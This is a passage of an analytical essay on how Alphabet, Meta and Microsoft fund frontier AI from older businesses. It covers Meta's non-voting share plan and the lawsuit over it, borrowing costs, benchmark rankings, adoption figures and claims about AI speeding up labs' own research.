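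Zuckerberg did not have to give way, because he held a majority of the votes in 2022 and nobody could remove him. Meta didn't need outside money either. Its free cash flow in 2022 was $18.4 billion, and it had $40.7 billion in cash and securities against $9.9 billion of debt. It also spent $27.9 billion on buybacks that year, enough to pay for Reality Labs twice over.

The need to keep staff may have been a stronger reason for Zuckerberg to make the cuts. Meta's costs for 2022 included about $12 billion of pay in shares, and an engineer who had received stock at $300 saw it lose two thirds of its value. Meta would have had to issue far more shares to make up the loss, or risk losing people. Zuckerberg also came to think the cuts were good for Meta. In March 2023 he told employees that a leaner organisation had worked faster than he expected, which suggests that the revolt partly persuaded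 him rather than forced him.

The episode is good evidence that a founder with majority control will respond to a falling share price, but weaker evidence that shareholders could stop AI research. Shareholders wanted Meta to drop a project with few customers, and its founder protected that project while cutting other things. If he feels as strongly about his AI lab, a similar revolt in 2027 might lead him to cut jobs and data centres before he cut anything from the lab.

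### A need for hundreds of billions

Meta decided in late 2025 that it needed outside capital to help fund its AI programme, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). Forecasts presented to the board in May 2026 showed that Meta would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that autumn, according to a company filing cited in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026).

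New voting shares would reduce Zuckerberg's voting power, which buybacks had helped raise from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6%. Meta spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025, but by October 2026 it had made none for four quarters. It was still paying its staff in shares, at a cost of $21 billion in the first nine months of 2026. So the AI programme was already slightly weakening Zuckerberg's control before Meta sold any new shares to the public.

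Zuckerberg told a committee of independent directors that he would not support a significant sale of shares that reduced his voting power. Its members were DoorDash chief executive Tony Xu, former ambassador Robert Kimmitt and former Microsoft employee Charlie Songhurst. They negotiated with him for eight months, met 33 times, and at one point discussed resigning.

In October 2026 they settled on a new class of non-voting shares, Class C. Meta would give every shareholder one Class C share for each share they already held. It could then sell more Class C shares to investors, pay staff with them or use them to buy companies, without reducing anyone's votes. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), holding companies tied to Zuckerberg, with 56.1% of the votes, approved the plan in writing the day after the board did, without a shareholder meeting.

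The committee gave competition for money as one reason to act quickly, although it noted that Meta had enough for its current needs. Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were all asking investors to fund AI, and the committee thought it important to raise capital "before competitors saturate various funding options".

### The wealth tax

Zuckerberg also had a personal reason to want non-voting shares. Californians were due to vote on November 3 on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. Gioino (2026), in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*, estimates that he could owe $12 billion. To pay the tax, he would have had to sell shares or borrow against them, and each Class B share he sells loses nine of its ten votes.

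*Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August Zuckerberg asked for 20 new Class C shares for every existing share, along with a pay package. The committee called this excessive and offered a smaller dividend of non-voting shares, which would be paid only if California's proposed tax became law and would be just large enough to cover his tax bill. Zuckerberg did not want to negotiate again whenever another state proposed a similar tax. On September 6 he told the committee that he would have to start moving out of California by the middle of the month.

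The final terms, set out in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), let him sell 20% of his Class C shares at any time. He can sell the other 80% only if he also sells or converts a matching number of voting shares. But Meta will release 2.5% of his original Class C shares from that condition every quarter while he works full-time as an executive or as executive chair, so releasing the remaining 80% takes eight years. He also agreed to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years.

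By the end of that period, he could have sold half his Meta stake and kept all his votes. He would bear about 7% of any loss in Meta's value, instead of 13%, while still deciding how much it spends.

How much did his control really depend on the new shares? His holding companies own 315.8 million Class B shares with 56.1% of the votes, so Meta's shares carry about 5.63 billion votes in all. Meta could sell nearly 1.2 billion new one-vote shares before his 60.6% fell to half. According to Gerut, such a sale would raise about $700 billion, which implies a price of about $590 per share. At that price, and if he sold nothing himself, smaller sales would have these effects:

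| New voting shares sold by Meta, $ billion | Zuckerberg's votes afterwards |
|---|---|
| 22.5 | 60.2% |
| 97.5 | 58.9% |
| 300 | 55.6% |
| 700 | 50.0% |

Meta could thus have raised $300 billion in the ordinary way and left Zuckerberg with a comfortable majority of the votes. His own sales reduce his share of the votes much more per dollar. If he sold $12 billion of Class B shares to pay the tax, his share would fall to 58.9%, the same as if Meta had sold $97.5 billion of new voting shares. This supports the committee's view that he was not close to losing control and that the tax was the biggest threat to it. Meta did need capital, but that does not explain why the plan lets him sell so many shares.

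The 20% that he could sell at once was worth about $23.8 billion, twice his possible tax bill, although he would owe other taxes on the sale. Californians rejected Proposition 40 in November, but the agreement did not depend on the result.

### Shareholders in court

Two pension funds and two individual investors sued Zuckerberg and Meta's directors in Delaware on October 27. They allege that Zuckerberg bullied the committee by threatening to block new voting shares and to leave California. They call the threat to leave empty because the tax would have applied to anyone who lived in the state on January 1, 2026. They also question the committee's independence. Xu disclosed that he is a friend of Zuckerberg's, and the plaintiffs say Xu gave at least $2 million to a campaign against the tax.

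In *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote*, Libbey (2026) describes two earlier disputes that ended differently. In 2012, more than 85% of the Class A votes cast were against Google's plan to issue non-voting shares, but Page and Brin passed it with their own votes. Google settled the resulting lawsuit by promising to compensate shareholders if the new shares traded too cheaply, and issued them in 2014. Zuckerberg proposed a similar plan in 2016. Facebook's *Preserving Founder-Led Structure to Focus on the Long Term* (2016) explained that shareholders would receive two non-voting shares for each share they held. Holders of more than 70% of the shares owned by outsiders opposed the plan. Facebook dropped it in September 2017, five days before a lawsuit over it was due to go to trial.

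In November 2026 the Delaware court agreed to hold a hearing in early January on whether to block the new plan temporarily. Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing* reports that Meta had wanted a full trial before January 19, when the change was due to take effect. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that the same court has blocked a restructuring meant to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet company.

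*Facebook-Konzern* (Knauth, 2026) reports that Meta then promised not to issue Class C shares during the case. According to *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus* (Dobler, 2026), the trial will be in April 2027, and the new company charter still takes effect in January.

So a lawsuit by four shareholders achieved what 84% support in an advisory vote had not, but it has delayed only one of Meta's ways of raising money. By October 26, five days after publishing the Class C plan, Meta had already arranged to sell $22.5 billion of ordinary voting shares and 250 million securities backed by convertible preferred stock, similar to the preferred shares Alphabet sold in June.

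The voting shares are part of a forward sale. Banks borrow existing shares and sell them to investors immediately, and Meta later delivers new shares to the banks in exchange for the money. The sale would reduce Zuckerberg's votes by only about 0.4 percentage points, which may be why he accepted it after refusing any significant reduction. 金融界's *Meta因股东诉讼暂缓发行无投票权C类股 原计划集资975亿美元* (2026) puts Meta's whole equity programme at $97.5 billion. Even if Meta had to use voting shares for all of it, he would keep almost 59% of the votes.

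### The share prices of October 2026

Investors had a chance to react to the spending when the three companies published their results in October. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11% in after-hours trading and Meta's by about 6%, while Microsoft's rose by about 5%. These movements look like a verdict on free cash flow, which was negative at Alphabet and Meta and positive at Microsoft. But each company had other news:

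| | Shares after hours | Other news | Spending plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | −11% | Search grew 12%, against 15% expected; cloud revenue doubled | Forecast for 2026 confirmed, with a large increase in 2027 |
| Meta | −6% | $9.9 billion settlement charge; $25 billion court order; Class C plan | Bottom of the 2026 range raised by $5 billion |
| Microsoft | +5% | Azure grew 48% | Higher spending expected next quarter |

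Disappointing growth in search explains Alphabet's fall at least as well as the cash flow does. Gerut reports that David Wagner, the fund manager, thought the cloud business had done its job and that "the problem is everything else". Meta's fall is hard to interpret because its legal costs, weak cash flow and new share class all became public on the same day.

Microsoft spent a larger part of its revenue on equipment than Alphabet did, but its shares rose, so investors were not punishing heavy spending in itself. They may care more about whether a company can cover the spending from its own cash. Some of the rise could also be relief that Microsoft had spent less than it forecast.

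None of the three companies cut its plans. Alphabet lost more than $280 billion in market value within hours, more than it plans to spend on equipment in all of 2026, but it still confirmed its forecast. The loss fell on shareholders and did not reduce the company's cash.

Lower share prices mean that Alphabet and Meta would have to sell more shares to raise the same amount, but not many more. Alphabet's price had fallen 12.6% by the next day, so it would need to sell 14% more. Meta's fell 6%, a tenth of its fall in 2022, so it would need to sell 6% more. If Meta also had to make up the value its staff lost on new grants of stock, the extra cost would be about $1.7 billion a year, compared with capital expenditure of roughly $140 billion.

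Non-voting shares are unlikely to be much harder to sell than voting ones. Alphabet's Class A shares, which carry votes, and its Class C shares, which don't, have usually traded at nearly the same price, because a vote is worth little when the founders always win. Meta's Class C shares would deny investors a vote that has never decided anything, but investors could still refuse to buy them.

### What lenders charge

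A company's credit spread is the extra interest it pays compared with the US government, and it widens when lenders see more risk. In October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds after receiving orders for about $125 billion. On the longest bonds, which run for 40 years, it paid about 1.1 percentage points more than the government.

The same month, Meta raised money less directly for Hyperion, a huge data centre in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital took 80% of a joint venture that owns the site, and Meta kept 20% and agreed to rent the buildings. Investors lent the project about $27 billion at a spread of 2.25 percentage points, twice what they charged Meta itself. The extra interest is about $310 million a year, less than a day of Meta's capital expenditure in 2026. Meta paid it to keep the debt off its own balance sheet, so its managers evidently worry about how much the company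 appears to owe.

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will not repay. At the end of 2025, S&P gave Microsoft its highest grade, AAA, Alphabet the second highest and Meta the fourth. All three still owe little compared with what they earn. In September 2026, Alphabet's and Meta's long-term debts each equalled about eight months of the company's operating cash flow. Microsoft's equalled three months, although its future lease payments equalled another 29 months of cash flow.

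Lenders became nervous about Oracle, which has a much weaker credit rating, after it borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI. By December 2025, the yearly cost of insuring its debt against default had risen above 1.2% of the amount insured, the highest since 2009. Pressure from lenders changed where Oracle got its money more than how much it spent. Oracle kept building, and early in 2026 it said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half of it by selling shares and similar securities.

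Higher interest rates would not stop Alphabet's spending either. If lenders charged one percentage point more on another $50 billion of debt, Alphabet would pay an extra $500 million a year, about 0.3% of its operating income.

Meta could reach a limit sooner because of how much it wants to raise. Borrowing another $300 billion at 5.5% would cost $16.5 billion a year in interest, or 13% of its annual operating cash flow, and raise its debt to about three times that cash flow. Its credit rating would almost certainly fall. That is probably why Meta's managers wanted to sell shares as well as bonds. Selling shares gives shareholders an influence they did not have when Meta was buying its shares back.

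### If investors refused

Until 2026, Alphabet and Meta could use their own profits to build whatever their managers wanted. Their plans now exceed their cash flow, so they also need money from shareholders and lenders, who can refuse. One way to estimate the effect of a refusal is to assume that investors buy no new shares or bonds from either company in 2027 and that both companies' operating cash flows grow by 10%.

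Alphabet would bring in about $198 billion, roughly $100 billion less than its expected capital expenditure for 2027, which Gerut puts at $300 billion. It could cover the gap for a year or two from its cash and securities, if it could sell the securities at a good price, or it could keep capital expenditure at roughly the 2026 level. Meta would bring in about $142 billion, which is also close to its 2026 spending, and it has $82.4 billion in reserve.

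Outside investors can therefore keep the spending from growing but cannot end it. Even the highest earlier estimates of research costs, $82 billion a year at Alphabet and $60 billion at Meta, would fit within those budgets, although Alphabet has already promised much of its money to suppliers.

A stand-alone lab whose costs exceeded its sales would have to cut research when its savings ran out. But Meta's lab could keep growing at the middle growth rate for one to two years by taking chips and cash from the rest of the company.

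Investors could also refuse to fund one company while funding the others. Alphabet's share sale in June 2026 showed that they were still willing to pay for AI. If only Meta lost their support, better-funded rivals would move ahead, which might worry Zuckerberg more than a low share price. That pressure would be weaker if investors stopped investing in all AI companies at once.

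## Have these companies' models run ahead of what the market uses?

Google, Meta and Microsoft could pay for frontier research for some time without any growth in AI sales, and investors could slow that spending but probably not end it. If this changes the pace of AI, it should affect the companies' models as well as their accounts. If profits from older businesses are decisive, the three companies should have better models than Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on AI sales and investors. And if those profits let research run ahead of the market, the three companies' models should be improving faster than people adopt them.

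### Who has the best model?

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines the results of several benchmarks into one score called the Intelligence Index. It changes the tests as models improve. In September 2026 it added a set of long office projects designed by industry experts and dropped a science exam that had become too easy for the best models. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on version 4.2 and 50 on version 5.

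Google's models fell behind in the year before Gemini 4. In November 2025 its Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the best model in the world, and OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red". By August 2026, Kan and colleagues ranked Gemini eighth or ninth. They called Gemini 3.5 Flash a flop and reported that Google had quietly cancelled the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon ended the slump on September 30, matching OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and scoring 23 points more than Google's previous large model (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026)). Four weeks later Google took first place with Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026)), but held it for less than three weeks. By November 18 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, and Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, had entered in third place (Artificial Analysis' *Google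 continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026)).

Meta reached the top group earlier. In early September its Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). In October Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Muse Wonder Full at launch, according to Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

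The companies' scores on the Intelligence Index:

| | Mid-October 2026, version 4.2 | Mid-November 2026, version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 58 | first place |
| OpenAI | 53 | second place |
| Google | 53 | 61, third place |
| Meta | 56 (Muse Wonder Full) | 44 (Muse Wonder) |

Meta's fall looks worse than it was because the two scores belong to different models. The score of 44, from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), is for the model that Meta sells to developers, while Muse Wonder Full is available only to subscribers to Meta's coding tool. If the new version of the index lowered Muse Wonder Full's score by three points, as it did Argon's, the model would score about 53, still eight points behind Google.

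A second index, from Epoch AI, shows a similar pattern up to October. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI and Anthropic had the top three models before Gemini 4. On October 23, Epoch AI gave Argon 166 points, three fewer than the joint leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That was the closest Google had come to the lead since February.

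A single score also hides differences between tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first overall, it led on four of the nine tests, but not in coding or office work. Its successor, Neon, roughly matches Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent and costs $6.86 per task, compared with $15.47 for Claude. Public indexes also can't rank models that companies keep private.

Microsoft's strongest evidence is about a base model, which is what a lab has after the first and most expensive stage of training, before it teaches the model to follow instructions or use tools. In October, Mustafa Suleyman told staff that Microsoft's new base model was better than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter as much computing to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report based on *Business Insider*.

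Suleyman was more modest in public a month later. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he put the two models "in the same ballpark" and gave Microsoft's log-perplexity on OpenAI's test as 0.819. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and OpenAI's newest models below 0.8. Microsoft was therefore behind the newest models by at least 0.019, about a quarter of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

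### Why more money has not bought a lead

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two stand-alone labs, held the top two places in November 2026, so profits from older businesses were not decisive. But this was during a boom, when investors were still willing to back both labs. The cross-subsidy should matter most when investors are unwilling, and there is no evidence from 2026 about its effect in those conditions.

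Google's profits did not prevent its slump, which Kan and colleagues blamed mainly on people and culture. On August 5, the day Google replaced Hassabis as head of DeepMind, it announced that Jeff Dean, who had started the TPU programme, was leaving to found a company called Discovery Loop. Three other senior researchers went with him. Google can fund research without sales, but Kan and colleagues describe a pattern in which leading researchers quit anyway, raise billions from investors and spend the money on chips in Google's own cloud.

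Kan and colleagues also considered a hopeful case, in which a new team would start over and might catch up, but put the odds at basically zero. Google had the top-ranked model less than twelve weeks later. This is strong evidence against their forecast, but weaker evidence that the departures did no harm. Argon appeared only eight weeks after Dean's departure, so the people who left had probably done much of the work on it, and any damage would show up in later models.

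Google gives a different reason for the recovery. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind credited Argon's unusually high score to more computing and organisational investment. If so, the earlier weakness came partly from how managers had divided chips that Google could already afford.

Depending on sales may also have helped the stand-alone labs focus on the right problems. A lab that lives on what programmers and companies pay soon learns whether its model can finish a job. Google, which doesn't depend on those sales, could learn this more slowly. Argon solved 57% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4, which tests how well an AI agent works through a computer's command line, while its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved about 4%. Artificial Analysis notes that agentic work had historically been a weak area for Gemini, though the scores don't prove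 that a lack of paying customers was the cause.

At Meta and Microsoft, a late start explains much of the gap. Meta set up its new lab in June 2025, and fifteen months later it had the third-ranked model but almost no AI sales. This is the strongest evidence of how much the cross-subsidy can do, since advertising paid for that rise. Meta did not reach first place, though, and by November it was slipping back.

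Suleyman's claim about computing is also consistent with Microsoft having started late. Training methods improve so fast that a company starting a year after its rival should need only about a third of the computing to match it. Matching last year's best model costs much less than building this year's, so Microsoft may find the next step harder.

### How fast is uptake growing?

Capability and uptake are hard to compare because they have no common unit. Google's rise from 30 to 53 points between February and September 2026 does not mean that its models became 77% more capable. Capability can also rise quickly on one kind of task and slowly on another. Epoch AI found that in six months the best models went from struggling to finish the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty.

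Epoch AI also gave six leading models eleven tasks from its own work, with roughly the information a new employee would get. None could reliably meet Epoch's standards. The models were best at well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, and fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Employers may hesitate to hand over such work because of the models' limits rather than because they are slow to adopt AI.

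The companies publish several measures of uptake, and all of them are rising fast:

| | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the Gemini app | 1 billion, October 2026 | 650 million a month, October 2025 |
| Tokens through Google's own Gemini interface | 22 billion a minute, second quarter of 2026 | 10 billion a minute, two quarters before |
| Paid Copilot seats at Microsoft | 30 million, July 2026 | 20 million, one quarter before |
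| People who have set up Meta's Muse agent | over 10 million, October 2026 | launched in September 2026 |

The latest Gemini user figure comes from Pichai, as reported by Xinhua, and the earlier one comes from Alphabet's call with analysts a year before. If both count monthly users, the number grew by about half. The token figures come from Kan and colleagues. The figures for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office workers, come from Herrera, and a "seat" is a licence for one person.

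Cloud sales are growing quickly, and customers want more than the companies can supply. Google offered both Argon and Carbon to selected customers first, and Meta has held back Muse's worldwide launch because it lacks computing power. If models had run far ahead of the market, one would expect finished models and idle chips to be waiting for buyers. In late 2026, a shortage of machines was limiting adoption at least as clearly as any reluctance among users.

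Excess demand for cloud computing is weak evidence that ordinary companies have adopted AI. Some of that demand comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which need machines for research as well as to serve customers. A lab that rents a million chips to train its next model adds to cloud revenue before anybody has used that model.

Kan and colleagues estimate that Google's Gemini was earning revenue at an annual rate of $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The line in Alphabet's accounts that consists largely of model development was running at about $23 billion a year. Gemini's revenue would have covered about half of that even if serving its customers had cost nothing. By this measure, Google's research was ahead of what customers paid for, and profits from its older businesses covered the difference. The revenue estimate leaves out whatever better models added to search and other products.

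### What users, seats and tokens leave out

Somebody who asks AI one question a month and somebody who works with it all day each count as one user. Suppose a billion people each use a chatbot for one minute a week, or about 17 million hours in total. If 10 million programmers each use an AI agent for 20 hours a week, their total is 200 million hours, twelve times as much from a hundredth as many people.

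Paid seats are better evidence because a buyer has decided that the product is worth the money, but the buyer is usually an employer, whose employees may never open it. Microsoft told analysts in January 2026 that businesses paid for more than 450 million seats of Microsoft 365, its office software, so only about one in fifteen would have Copilot. In the September quarter, the number of customers using Copilot credits under usage-based billing grew by more than 75%. These customers are certainly using the product, but Microsoft did not say how much.

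Token counts measure how much text models process, so they reflect heavy use better than user counts do, but they are a poor measure of work done. In the tests of September 2026, Argon and GPT-6 Astra had the same overall score, but Argon wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra wrote 27,000. A company that switched from OpenAI's model to Google's could more than double its token use without getting any more done. Agents that reread long files or repeat failed attempts also add tokens. Google's half-price launch offers may have raised token use further.

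In the normal-technology account's terms, most of these figures show early adoption or deployment, which means that people can use a model. They don't show diffusion, the slower change in how people work. For example, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites a survey which found that most American doctors used AI, but that included software for transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

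Those figures are old, and how deeply people use AI may have changed a lot since. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. A company can also change how people use AI without waiting for them to learn. Hardly anybody chose ChatGPT's "thinking" models until OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to them automatically, and use of them then rose dramatically. A badly designed menu had caused some of the gap between what models could do and what people did with them. Google and Microsoft can close such gaps faster than most companies because they control software that billions of people already use.

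The published figures therefore cannot show that capability is growing faster than uptake in general. They fit the narrower conclusion that access is spreading about as fast as the companies can supply it, while changes in how people work are slower and much harder to measure.

### Is AI speeding up the labs' own research?

Some of the companies' managers are deliberately spending ahead of sales. At a conference in Berkeley in August 2026, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, said that AI revenue could not yet support the industry's capital expenditure. He said the main reason for investing anyway was recursive self-improvement, according to 鲍's *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, a report on a Chinese financial website. Sekhon called the spending the largest scientific bet in history, bigger than the Apollo programme. He also warned that it could leave the industry in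 an "air pocket", with the data centres built but the revenue still missing.

Sekhon used "full self-improvement" to mean models that redesign their own architecture and build new models without people. He said current technology was far from that. AI companies already use models to help design parts of other models, which he compared to using one steam engine to make the next. He thought full self-improvement would probably arrive within a few years. Two researchers at the same event, Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI, suggested 2027 or 2028.

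Google DeepMind's own measurements in October 2026 showed no significant acceleration. Decrypt reports that AI was writing most of the lab's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. Only Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to computing and organisation.

The lab's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic a month later. He told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that he also credited it with the faster pace of releases.

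Both statements may be true. Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Google had also released three more Gemini 4 models since Argon, and the October findings could not have covered all of them. Or AI may have become a large part of how DeepMind makes progress without speeding it up. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a lab might need more help every year to keep its index rising at the same rate.

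AI can write most of the code and still speed up research only modestly. Suppose a researcher at the imaginary company Harbour spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 24 hours choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, it takes 3.2 hours and the week's work takes 27.2, so research becomes 47% faster. Even if the coding took no time, research would be only 67% faster, unless AI also helped with the other 24 hours. Some of that time is spent waiting for chips, which a better programmer cannot shorten. The models also did badly at interpreting results in Epoch AI's trial.

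The pace of releases is poor evidence either way, because a lab can release models more often by making each improvement smaller. Google released four models in seven weeks, but before that it had gone more than seven months without a new model above its small Flash range. Carbon improved on Argon by nine points, while Neon improved on Carbon by only one, though it was also about 17% cheaper per task. DeepMind's October measurements are better evidence because they track capability over time, and because a company raising money for AI has little reason to understate its progress.

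### Does capability matter before anyone buys it?

If Google or Meta did get far ahead of the market, Kapoor and Narayanan would say this changes little by itself, because AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it. In their guide, they argue that even a model that improves its own design cannot remove outside obstacles, such as laws, a lack of real-world data or a hospital's way of working. If an unreleased model could run an air traffic control system, the authorities would still have to replace mid-twentieth-century equipment before using it.

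A counterargument is that an AI lab can use its own model for research as soon as it works, without persuading customers or waiting for a purchasing department. If the model makes researchers more productive, it helps them build a better one, so capability can grow without any sales. Kapoor and Narayanan can fairly call this deployment too, but it avoids most of the delays they expect elsewhere. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

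Automated research would also make profits from older businesses last much longer if its gains kept compounding. In the earlier calculation, Alphabet's runway was between 1.0 and 2.3 years if its research costs grew 2.4-fold a year and its cash grew by 10%. If AI doubled the output of each research dollar every year, Alphabet could keep up the same rate of progress with costs growing only 1.2-fold a year, and its runway would be between 9 and 20 years. If that doubling happened only once, Alphabet would gain only about eleven months. Nothing in DeepMind's October results suggests that the gains had begun to compound.

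The longer runway also assumes that Google would use the gains from automated research to cut spending. Anthropic and OpenAI can use their models for research too, and might use the gains to move faster. Google would then have to choose between saving money and keeping pace with them. Automated research would help a subsidised lab most if its rivals could no longer afford the chips to run it.

Google and Meta can also put a model into search and advertising without selling it, and there it can affect billions of people who never decided to adopt AI. Those effects still come from deployment, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, but AI sales figures would not show them.

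Outsiders mostly learn about unreleased capabilities from what the companies choose to publish. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that frontier labs report the log-perplexity of their base models and agree on limits they would not cross until safety monitoring caught up. A lab could report this number before it had a product to sell. Faisal reports that Microsoft was the first lab to respond, with a score of 0.819.
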